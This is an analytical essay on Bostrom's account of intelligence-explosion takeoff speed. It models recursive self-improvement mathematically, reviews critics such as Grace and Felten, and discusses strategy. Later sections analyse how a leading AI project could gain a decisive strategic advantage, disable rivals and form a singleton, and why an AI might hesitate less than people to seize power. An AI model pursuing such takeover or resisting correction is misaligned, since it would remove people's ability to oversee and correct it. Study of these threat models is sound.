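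Along the way, the machine may pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. It is not certain to do so, because he fixes both baselines at the level of 2014. If the rest of the world were also improving quickly, a machine could become strongly superintelligent by 2014 standards while most of its progress still came from outsiders' work.

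Bostrom then distinguishes three classes of takeoff by how long they last and what people could do in the time.

| Class | Duration | Room to respond | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | People can test different approaches in turn, train experts and negotiate treaties | News has plenty of time to get out |
| Moderate | Months or years | People can apply existing systems to the problem, but can't develop new ones | A small group might keep the project secret |
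| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | People can do little that they haven't prepared beforehand | Word hardly has time to spread |

These durations skip from days to months, but in the next chapter Bostrom counts weeks as fast. The "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 would therefore be a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky said his argument could still hold if the process took two years, but Bostrom's categories would make that a moderate takeoff.

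### Effort divided by difficulty

On page 65 Bostrom gives the equation for which the chapter is best known:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so a good engineer counts for more than a poor one. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, defined as the inverse of its response to a given amount of effort. If 100 units of effort raise a machine's score by five points a month, its recalcitrance is 20. If the effort doubles, the score rises by ten points a month if recalcitrance stays the same, and by five if recalcitrance also doubles.

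Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He also points out that anyone who knew the effort and the resulting progress could calculate the recalcitrance. A more basic limit is that recalcitrance is then whatever number balances the equation, so no rate of progress could contradict it. People who expect a takeoff of an hour and people who expect one of two centuries can both accept the equation. Predicting the speed requires separate evidence about how effort and recalcitrance will change around the human level.

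The equation usefully separates how hard a system is to improve from how much effort goes into improving it. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that an AI's rate of development depends on the supply of good improvements, the AI's resources and its skill in using them. In the equation, the first is part of recalcitrance and the other two are part of optimization power. This separation makes it easy to see that progress can accelerate while improvements get harder to find, as long as effort grows faster than difficulty. It is also clear that a machine can contribute more and more to its own design without its progress speeding up at all.

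Recalcitrance can both rise and fall. Bostrom compares this to solving a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy to find, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left for them to go.

### Why improvement might get easier

On page 68, Bostrom calls it "a very unsafe assumption" that getting from human level to far above it is harder than reaching human level, which is what most people would guess. His clearest example is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in fine detail and running it as a program. To make the first human emulation, engineers might need hundreds of scanning machines and software that can interpret the images. They could then improve the emulation by editing the program, for example by adding neurons to some part of the cortex and seeing what happened. Recalcitrance would drop sharply when the first emulation worked,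 and would probably rise again after the engineers had made the easy changes.

For other kinds of AI, he thinks recalcitrance depends on the design, and he describes cases in which it might be low. In one, the field is missing a single insight. Everything else is already in place, so when programmers find it, the AI goes from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. Yudkowsky had a very similar suspicion, that general intelligence might become much more powerful when its last part was added. Recalcitrance really would fall in this case. But the same thing could happen with any technology, and the chapter gives no evidence that AI is especially likely to be one idea short.

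In another case, an AI has two parts, one made of specialized techniques and one that reasons generally, and it uses whichever part's answer is better. Suppose the specialized part scores 50, and the general part starts at 10 and doubles every month. For two months observers see the score stay at 50. Then it rises to 80, and a month later to 160. The system seems to them to have suddenly become easy to improve, although the general part was doubling all along.

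This is a good reason not to trust a flat curve, but not to expect a fast takeoff, because the speed of the rise is whatever speed one assumed for the general part. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes this objection, arguing that Bostrom gives no reason to think progress on the critical part would be anywhere near fast enough.

On page 70, Bostrom quotes a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that people think of the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, when they are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds. He argued that an AI could therefore pass mice and chimpanzees while everyone still called it dumb, and then go "from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein in the course of one month" or so. Bostrom uses the passage to argue that people may underrate progress below the human level and so overestimate recalcitrance.

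A narrow human range isn't necessarily quick to cross, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* also points out. The gap between a good sprinter's time for 100 metres and the world record is a fraction of a second, and most good sprinters never close it. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from the level of a decent amateur to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. Humans made all the improvements to those programs, however, so the chess example doesn't rule out a faster crossing by a machine that improves itself.

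Bostrom is more confident in the diagram's caption than in the main text of this passage. In the main text, he says only that it is "possible" that people make this mistake. In the caption, he says that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than improving it until it is much cleverer than any human. The caption's claim is nearly the whole case for a fast takeoff, but the surrounding argument supports only the weaker claim in the main text.

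Bostrom concludes that it is difficult to predict how hard a human-level AI's algorithms would be to improve. But there are other ways to improve a system, and two of them might be easy even if improving the algorithms is hard.

The first is content, meaning what the system knows. Bostrom describes TextRunner, a program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. He imagines a distant descendant that reads as fast as TextRunner but understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old would. It thinks much faster than an adult but knows much less, so its general ability might be about human level. In his scenario, it masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks and is then at least weakly superintelligent.

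The other is hardware. A project can rent more computers and run more copies of its program, or run the same program faster. A million dollars could scale up a system that began on one personal computer by a factor of thousands. Specialized chips might multiply its computing power by another ten to a hundred, and building new factories would add more, though normally over several years. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom also mentions taking over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both call such unused resources an "overhang", but Bostrom makes the more modest claim that hardware might add several orders of magnitude of computing power soon after the system reached human level.

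Bostrom thinks an overhang of algorithms, designed before any machine can run them, is less likely, but he gives a real example in an endnote. Researchers shelved neural networks because the networks needed too much computing power, then returned to them when graphics chips made them practical to run. The networks then began winning contests.

### Why effort should grow

A fast takeoff doesn't strictly require any of this. Bostrom observes on page 73 that one could happen even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough. He expects effort to grow in two phases.

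Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from people. When a project shows that its approach works, its researchers work harder, and its backers hire more of them and buy more computers. If human-level AI came as a surprise, a small project could suddenly become the focus of research around the world, though some of that work would go to its competitors.

After the crossover, most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, so any gain in its ability also increases that effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows exponentially, and Bostrom says the doubling time might be "mere seconds in some scenarios". This is the same idea as the reinvested interest in Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", in a new notation. Bostrom works through an example in a text box, and an endnote cites Yudkowsky for a similar one.

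Most of what Yudkowsky argued in 2008 is still in Superintelligence. Bostrom puts the overhangs, the missing piece and the village idiot comparison under recalcitrance, and the compounding under optimization power. The main omission is Yudkowsky's "keyhole", the narrow range of returns that would allow a soft takeoff.

Bostrom was wise to leave out the keyhole argument, and one of his own endnotes suggests why. Computing power per dollar had doubled every eighteen months or so, but chip makers had also put more and more people and money into achieving this. If each doubling needs more effort than the last and the doublings still arrive on schedule, growing effort has roughly offset growing difficulty, as it did in this industry for decades. Humans supplied that effort, not a self-improving AI, but the example still makes the balance that the keyhole requires look less improbable.

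### The verdict

Bostrom states his conclusion twice. On page 65, before the argument begins, he concedes that a change of this size and speed has no precedent "outside myth and religion". (An endnote adds that nuclear war is widely recognized as one way the existing order could end in minutes or hours.) He then says he will give reasons for thinking a slow takeoff improbable, and that if a takeoff occurs "it will likely be explosive".

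By page 77 Bostrom is more guarded. He says the shape of the recalcitrance curve around the human level "is not yet well characterized", and that it isn't known how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI's software or add hardware. The first such machine might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which would be expensive to scale up a thousandfold, and chips might have stopped getting cheaper by then. He writes that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely", but that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

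Bostrom's claims that takeoff will likely be explosive and that a slow takeoff is not excluded are consistent. Someone who thought an explosive takeoff was 80% likely could make both. A reader who remembers only the first claim will think Bostrom agrees with Yudkowsky, and one who remembers only the second will think he has retreated. He doesn't give a probability for either, and he warns in the book's preface that many of its points are probably wrong.

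Bostrom's "explosive" also covers a wide range. He calls a takeoff of decades or centuries improbable, which leaves everything from minutes to years, and he doesn't say how the probability divides within that range. He has dropped the claim that a takeoff will probably be over in weeks. Someone who was certain that a takeoff would last three years could agree with his verdict entirely, and so could Yudkowsky, whose 2008 argument allowed for two years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore closer on which takeoffs are likely than their reputations suggest.

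The step from the body of the chapter to this verdict is harder to defend. Bostrom repeatedly shows that something *could* make recalcitrance low, then concludes that a slow takeoff is improbable. He describes "some possible circumstances" in which algorithms would be easy to improve, the "possibility" of rapid hardware expansion, and on page 74 "a real possibility" of a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance rose slightly.

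A defender could say that the possibilities together justify "likely". If a missing insight, unread content, spare hardware and a rush of new effort each had a 30% chance of making the takeoff fast or moderate, and the four were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But this calculation assumes independence, and the best criticism of the chapter applies to several of these possibilities at once.

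### Katja Grace's criticism

In October 2014 the researcher Katja Grace, who was leading an online reading group on the book, called the argument for a relatively fast takeoff one of its most controversial and said she didn't think it held. Her main objection is that projects would take the easy gains before their AI reached human level. Bostrom's fast reader gets a huge boost from the Library of Congress only if it has somehow reached human level without reading much. Grace asked why it wouldn't have read most of the Internet already, while its reading was still improving. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and useful, a project will have bought a lot of it before its AI is as clever as a person. The overhangs are also one-off gains, so a project that has used them can get nothing more from them.

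Later events have supported Grace on content. Developers trained large language models on much of the public web while the models were still well short of human-level general ability. Bostrom had partly conceded the point about hardware when he allowed that the first human-level machine might already be running on expensive supercomputers.

The best reply is that a resource may be useless to a system below a certain level of ability. A program that can't read gets nothing from a library, however long it has had access. One member of the reading group made this reply but also saw that the library would then no longer explain the jump, and that one would have to explain instead why the ability to read should appear suddenly. A weaker version of the reply is more convincing. A poor reader doesn't use up a library, since a better reader can learn more from the same books. Some of the overhang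 would then remain at the human level, though less than if the books were untouched.

The same member also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers lacked. Those resources could matter a lot to a few hackers, but not to a project with a government's budget.

If the overhangs are mostly gone, a fast takeoff has to come from growing effort. Grace objected that the chapter lacks numbers on this point. She pointed out that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. She wanted to know how much Bostrom expected effort to grow and where he thought the crossover would be.

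She used Google to show how far off a crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff use it too, but if they search for only a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their day, they save 0.05% of their working time. Their next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a difference far too small to notice. Google would be near the crossover only if its staff relied on its products for almost everything, so that improving them all by 10% made the staff nearly 10% more productive.

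An AI that does research is a better candidate than a search engine because research is what improves it. By the same arithmetic, though, getting 10% better would add little to the pace if the AI did 5% of the work of improving itself, and a great deal if it did 95%. Bostrom's argument requires the AI to go from doing a small share of that work to doing most of it, and he doesn't say in chapter 4 how long that would take.

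Grace also looked for evidence that more effort brings faster progress, which Bostrom's first phase assumes. She looked at renewable energy because public funding for it in rich countries rose sharply around 1980, after the second oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relation between funding and technical progress, and some of the progress curves were almost straight throughout the period. A reading-group member offered genome sequencing as a counterexample, since costs fell quickly after the Human Genome Project brought in money. Two technologies aren't enough to predict what would happen with AI, but they do show that a large increase in funding doesn't always speed up progress.

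Grace said the chapter's case for a fast takeoff was insufficient. She didn't conclude that the idea was false, and said that question would need a longer discussion.

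## What the equation implies when numbers are put in

Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* has almost no numbers outside one text box, which was part of Grace's complaint about it. A reader can supply numbers by assuming a specific pattern for how effort and difficulty change as a system becomes more capable. Bostrom's equation and Yudkowsky's compounding argument then become versions of a single formula, which can be used to calculate how long a takeoff would last under each.

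### One formula for both authors

Let I be a system's ability as a multiple of human level, so that I = 1 when the takeoff starts. Suppose that the effort going into the system and the difficulty of improving it each grow as some power of I. Dividing effort by difficulty then gives

dI/dt = g·I^(1−p)

where g is the growth rate at human level and p measures how fast improvement gets harder, net of the growing effort. The growth rate at any later point is g·I^(−p). If p is 0.5, a system that has become four times as able grows at half its original percentage rate.

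If recalcitrance is constant, the value of p depends on who does the work of improving the system. An AI that improves itself, with effort that rises in proportion to its ability, has p = 0. A system that relies on a human staff of fixed size has p = 1, because it gains the same number of points every month, and those points are a shrinking percentage of its total.

If p is below 0, the growth rate keeps rising, and the formula gives an infinite I after a finite time. If p is exactly 0, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If p is above 0, I follows a power of time, (1 + pgt)^(1/p), so its growth rate keeps falling but I never levels off.

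A system takes (N^p − 1)/(pg) to improve N-fold, or (ln N)/g when p = 0. The table uses a thousandfold gain to stand in for the whole takeoff. The initial doubling time is how long the system would take to double if it kept growing at its starting rate, so 18 months means g = (ln 2)/18, or about 3.9% a month.

| p | Shape of growth | Thousandfold gain, 18-month initial doubling time | Thousandfold gain, one-day initial doubling time |
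|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Infinite in finite time | 26 months | 1.4 days |
| 0 | Exponential | 15 years | 10 days |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 133 years | 88 days |
| 1 | Straight line | 2,160 years | 4 years |

The last two columns differ only in g. A system at p = 1 that starts with a one-day doubling time finishes in four years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. A system at p = 0 that doubles every 18 months takes nearly four times as long. The shape of the curve alone therefore doesn't determine how long a takeoff lasts.

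Yudkowsky's halving series of 1996 has p = −1, since each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling. His reinvested bond of 2008 and Bostrom's self-improving AI with constant recalcitrance both have p = 0. When p = 0, the value of g determines whether takeoff lasts a week or fifteen years, and neither author had a measurement of it.

The infinities needn't count against the formula. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI ability will become infinite. People who use such models expect them to fail before then, just as exponential models of population growth fail at some point. The curve could still fit well across many factors of ten before it fails.

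### Bostrom's worked example

Bostrom's text box, Box 4, contains the chapter's one calculation with a date at the end. He supposes that people apply a constant amount of effort, c, and that the system's ability doubles every 18 months as a result. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as ability rises, so he sets it equal to 1/I. He then adds the system's own effort, which he sets equal to its ability:

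dI/dt = (c + I)·I

In this equation I is on the same scale as effort, so human level is no longer 1. The crossover comes when I = c, and the 18-month doubling time makes c equal to ln 2/18 per month. Rearranging the equation gives

dt = (1/c)·(1/I − 1/(I + c)) dI

and adding up the time from the crossover onwards gives

t = (1/c)·ln(2I/(I + c)).

The first doubling brings I to 2c, where the logarithm is ln(4/3) and the time is 7.5 months. A thousandfold gain takes about 18 months. As I grows without limit, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches 2, so t approaches ln 2/c, which is exactly 18 months.

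That is the same as the 18-month doubling time Bostrom assumed before the crossover. If the system had been doubling every five years, the model would reach infinity five years after the crossover, and if it had been doubling every week, one week after. The calculation is correct, but its result always equals the doubling time assumed at the start, so it gives no independent reason to expect a takeoff of any particular length.

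The result is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's own classification. He places the crossover somewhere after human level, so the whole takeoff would last longer than the 18 months. His only numerical example of an intelligence explosion therefore takes much longer than the "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky predicted in 2008.

The gains are spread very unevenly over the 18 months, however. The first tenfold gain takes fifteen and a half months, the second about two months, and the third a week. If an AI were already doing a hundred times as much research as its makers before it reached human level overall, a thousandfold gain from there would take eight days. Bostrom's model could then describe a fast takeoff, but only if the crossover came well before human level, which is earlier than he placed it.

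The result depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance were constant, growth after the crossover would be roughly exponential, and at an 18-month doubling time a thousandfold gain would take more than a decade. Bostrom based his rate on progress in computer hardware and software. Chip makers had kept up their pace partly by spending more, but he thought that including software progress made the rate more plausible for constant effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites economic research suggesting that recalcitrance in hardware rises, since steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed an ever-increasing amount of research.

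Box 4 also treats feedback as continuous, as if every small gain in ability went straight back into research. Ord argues that the length of one trip round the loop, which he calls the generation time, matters a great deal. One AI has to design the next, and someone has to train and test it before it can contribute. If each trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, so ability can't become infinite by then, however large each gain is. In Yudkowsky's halving series the trips shrink towards zero, which is why the series reaches infinity. (Ord credits the same idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.)

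A training run can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). That is longer than Box 4 allows for its second tenfold gain. But developers can improve a model without retraining it, so three months isn't a firm minimum. Even a firm minimum wouldn't make a takeoff slow. A system that doubled its ability every three months would improve a thousandfold in two and a half years, and one that improved tenfold every three months would do so in nine months.

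### Returns to research

Economists have a version of the formula that separates two effects p combines. It comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt is proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and need coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Box 4 is equivalent to setting λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that adding researchers creates no duplication or need for coordination, and that ideas never get harder to find.

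Once AIs do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With the chips held fixed, L grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

This is the earlier family with p = β − λ. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, so that the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1, and slows when r is below 1. When research effort grows steadily, each doubling of all the research done so far yields r doublings of efficiency. After full automation, research effort comes from efficiency, so each doubling of effort leads to r further doublings. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, in the accelerating range.

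An r above 1 does not by itself make a takeoff fast. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r = 1.5 and p = −0.2. With an initial doubling time of 18 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 8 years. If the two exponents are swapped, r is 0.67 and the same gain takes about 32 years. Raising r from 0.67 to 1.5 therefore shortens the takeoff by a factor of about four, whereas cutting the initial doubling time from 18 months to one day would shorten it by a factor of nearly 550.

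The exponents may also change during the takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strength of every way that better software leads to further improvements, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. For example, if existing software contributes 0.4 directly and 0.7 through more capable AI researchers, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up. If those researchers then have to wait for computers to run experiments, the 0.7 might fall to 0.4, which would bring the total down to 0.8, and progress would start to slow. A takeoff could therefore accelerate at first and then slow down long before it reaches any physical limit.

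Efficiency can be measured, but Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence. It predicts more or faster AI researchers, which is closer to what Vinge called weak superhumanity than to a better kind of mind. Ord suggests treating the model as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Objections to the formula

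Bostrom's original equation is true by definition, but assuming a constant p makes it testable. If a system's growth rate halves while its ability quadruples, p is 0.5. If the growth rate doesn't halve again the next time ability quadruples, p isn't constant. The prediction therefore depends on the assumed shape of the returns. Ord warns that without strong assumptions about that shape, nobody can use returns measured over a limited period to confirm or rule out an explosion.

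A member of Grace's reading group asked why Bostrom had divided effort by difficulty. Bostrom says only that progress rises with effort and with the system's responsiveness to it, and many formulas would satisfy that. A simple quotient suggests that doubling effort doubles progress, which is not the case once effort is raised to the exponent λ. Box 4 also adds human and machine effort together, as if either could replace the other. If research needs both ideas and experiments, a million extra AI researchers might achieve very little without more computers for experiments. This objection is damaging to Box 4 but less so to the wider family, which can represent weaker returns to effort as a higher p.

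The choice of unit is a harder problem, and chess shows it most clearly. In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the points in their games. The ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computers and algorithms had improved exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be similar. If a machine's rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

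Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement. Felten accepted their arithmetic in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Exponentiating Elo gives a scale he called ExpElo, which predicts the same results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year, so their ExpElo had doubled every 2.4 years. The same games therefore give p = 1 on one scale and p = 0 on the other. Felten preferred Elo because chess players had used it long before the argument about AI, but that doesn't make it the right measure of intelligence.

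The choice of scale doesn't change how long progress takes, though. The time between a program's first win against a club player and its first win against Garry Kasparov is the same number of years on either scale. But "a thousand times as intelligent" refers to different machines on different scales, so the durations in the table are meaningful only if I is a count of something definite, such as the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run.

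Ord found that whether a quantity becomes infinite by some date stays the same under most changes of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm does too, so people using Elo and people using ExpElo would agree about whether a singularity was coming, though they might disagree about whether growth was faster than exponential. This agreement fails when one of the measures has a ceiling. For example, a system's average time between mistakes on a test becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%, but the system may still be bad at everything the test leaves out.

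Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, kept Bostrom's equation but objected to his conclusion. He supposed that effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence. The rate of improvement then approaches a constant, and intelligence grows steadily with no explosion. Benthall mistakenly wrote that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses it on page 66 and allows for a slight rise on page 74.

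Benthall's more original argument concerns prediction, which he thinks any intelligent system needs to improve itself. He models it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis on new data, and considers four ways to predict better. A system can calculate the update more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no basis for choosing better starting assumptions without data. It can gather more data, but that depends on the outside world. He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions much just by rewriting itself.

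This is a good argument against an AI that becomes superintelligent by thinking in isolation, but a much weaker one against Bostrom's AI, which rents computers and reads libraries. The limits on accuracy and speed also matter only to a system near them, and a program that used 1% of its hardware's potential could become a hundred times faster. Benthall's steady growth needn't be slow. It corresponds to p = 1, which gives a thousandfold gain in four years if the initial doubling time is one day.

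### Testing the keyhole

In the formula, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 0, a condition economists call a knife-edge. But a soft takeoff needn't be exponential, so this condition doesn't support Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, which says that a soft takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

Suppose a takeoff is "soft" if a thousandfold gain takes between 10 and 200 years. With an initial doubling time of 18 months, any p from about −0.13 to 0.58 gives a soft takeoff, whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows down. With an initial doubling time of one day, the range shifts to between 1.16 and 1.64. Returns would then have to diminish steeply, but a range of values for p would still give a soft takeoff.

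Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the argument, which doesn't depend on p, in his reply to Goetz. He said that the speeds humans find comfortable are a small part of the possible range. The range from one second to ten billion years spans about seventeen and a half factors of ten, and 10 to 200 years covers only 1.3 of them. If every factor of ten were equally likely, the chance of a soft takeoff would be about 7%.

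On the same assumption, however, a takeoff has a 49% chance of lasting less than ten years and a 44% chance of lasting more than 200. So even at its strongest, the argument supports a takeoff too slow for anyone alive to notice almost as much as it supports a hard one. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this when he said that AI would look either bottlenecked or explosive to humans. To predict a takeoff lasting weeks, he needed some other reason to favour short takeoffs.

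There is also no good reason to consider every factor of ten equally likely. Goetz pointed out in the same exchange that an AI starts out tied to human timescales because people do the work of improving it, perhaps for many years. Later, it depends on the human economy for parts. Its growth rate at the start of a takeoff should be roughly what human researchers had been achieving. Bostrom made the same assumption when he put 18 months into Box 4.

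From such a start, compounding alone is very unlikely to produce a takeoff of weeks. With an 18-month initial doubling time, a thousandfold gain within a month would need a p of about −26. Each 1% gain in ability would have to raise the growth rate by about 30%, compared with 1% in the halving series. A takeoff of weeks therefore needs a sudden jump in the growth rate, so Yudkowsky's overhangs and thresholds matter more to his prediction than the feedback loop he put first.

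Such a jump is possible. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands. With λ = 0.5, a thousand times as much labour would raise the growth rate about thirtyfold, cutting an 18-month doubling time to 17 days. At p = 0, a thousandfold gain would then take about six months, provided the AI researchers had enough computing power left for their experiments.

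## Which strategic advice depends on a fast takeoff

A six-month takeoff, like the one in the last calculation, would count as moderate in Bostrom's classification. People could do things in six months that they couldn't do in two days, so some strategic advice should depend on how long the takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both recommended working out how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone builds one. Both thought that a single system might well end up dominant, in which case its makers would have to get it right the first time. Bostrom also discussed whether governments would watch or restrict AI projects, and how well institutions could adapt once a takeoff had begun.

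| Advice | Fast takeoff | Moderate takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve control in advance | Essential before human-level AI | Still mostly needed before human-level AI | Needed before superintelligence, but much of the work can wait for human-level AI |
| Expect one winner | Yes, if rivals are months apart | Could go either way | Unlikely during the takeoff |
| Get the first system right | Everything may depend on it | Vital if the leader is far enough ahead | Helpful, but later systems matter too |
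| Watch or restrict projects | Only measures already in place can work | Existing agencies can act | There is time to create agencies and treaties |
| Rely on institutions to adapt | No | Only on those that can already act quickly | More reasonable, but still risky |

Bostrom didn't say whether a fast or a moderate takeoff was likelier, so the moderate column matters as much as the fast one.

### Solving control in advance

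In the book's preface, Bostrom says his basic reason for working on control is that people will probably get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. This reason doesn't depend on takeoff speed, because a machine that took fifty years to become unstoppable would be as hard to correct afterwards as one that took a day.

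Takeoff speed does change the deadline for finding a way to control the machines. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom writes, "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place". At the slower end of that range, someone might still manage a simple, prearranged act, like a president opening the nuclear briefcase. A control method would therefore have to be ready before any machine reached human level. In a slow takeoff, he expects people to find better solutions along the way, making most of the early preparations obsolete. They would still have to solve the problem before the machines became too powerful to correct, but they could do much of the work after human-level machines existed.

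A moderate takeoff is more like a fast one in that it leaves no time to develop new systems. In a year, a team might adapt a nearly finished control method, but it probably couldn't develop one from nothing, especially if it also had to persuade rival projects to use it.

Early research also loses value in a slow takeoff because so much more research would follow it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, point out that researchers don't yet know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may not help. Researchers in the middle of a slow takeoff would know much more, which could make their work several times as valuable. There would also be more of them. Public concern about AI might match or exceed concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times larger. An extra year of research today would be a tiny part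 of that total, but it could be a large part of all the work done before a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommend that safety researchers concentrate on fast takeoffs for now.

One reader asked them whether this depends on how likely success is in each case. It does to some extent, because if a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, extra work on it may achieve less than the same work on a case where success is achievable. They agreed that this called for an adjustment, but only a modest one, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is.

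Some of this work would be useful even without a sudden takeoff. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) thought the book gave useful guidance on designing less powerful AI systems to behave ethically, whether or not one dominant superintelligence ever arose.

### How far ahead the leader would be

The advice to expect one winner depends much more directly on speed. In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a world democracy or a set of self-enforcing global norms.

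Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. As evidence on the gaps, he uses six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country followed the first by roughly:

- 49 months for the fission bomb
- 36 months for the fusion bomb
- 4 months for launching a satellite
- 1 month for putting a person in space
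- 4 months for the intercontinental missile
- 60 months for missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If a takeoff lasted two days, the leader would almost certainly finish before its nearest rival began. If it lasted thirty years, several projects would probably be going through it at once.

These were large engineering projects, but AI may have more in common with mathematics. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered two of its main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Secrecy therefore preserved a lead of several years in work that required no factories.

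In a moderate takeoff, a lead can matter even when two projects' takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts one year, with the leader six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the rival.

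The example depends on the gains coming late. If both systems improved at a steady pace, the rival would be halfway to the leader's final level when the leader finished, and that might be enough for the rival to defend itself.

His proportions can be applied to longer takeoffs. If the last quarter of a takeoff comes after the crossover, a leader whose lead is longer than that quarter finishes before its rival reaches the crossover. In a one-year takeoff, this requires a lead of more than three months, and five of the six historical gaps were longer than that. A ten-year takeoff requires more than thirty months, which three of the gaps exceeded, and a thirty-year takeoff requires more than seven and a half years, which none did. Six cases are a very small sample, but they suggest a single winner becomes gradually less likely as the takeoff gets longer, with no sharp change at the boundary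 between Bostrom's classes.

A rival can also catch up by copying. Bostrom compares this to cycling, where the leader shelters the riders behind from the wind. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing, much as a rider who drops too far back loses the shelter. Bostrom also points out that an AI has no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets, but people would still be doing most of the work before the crossover, and they could leave or reveal what they know.

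Even a long lead doesn't guarantee domination. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and didn't form a singleton. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed a gentler approach, the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because he expected the other members of the United Nations to outvote him.

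Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would have fewer reasons than people do to hold back from seizing power. People are usually unwilling to bet everything they have for a chance at twice as much, and many follow moral rules whatever the payoff. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them can then turn on the other twenty-five. An AI that is a single agent has no such factions, and it needn't share the human dislike of risk. These arguments concern the kind of agent that holds the lead, so they apply equally whether the lead took a week or ten years to build.

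### Whether one project could outpace the world

In 2008 Hanson doubted that a small project could pull ahead of everyone else, and he repeated the objection in 2014 after reading Bostrom's book. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people and might greatly speed up the world economy. But he couldn't see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could, within a few weeks, go from losing to a single human to taking over the world.

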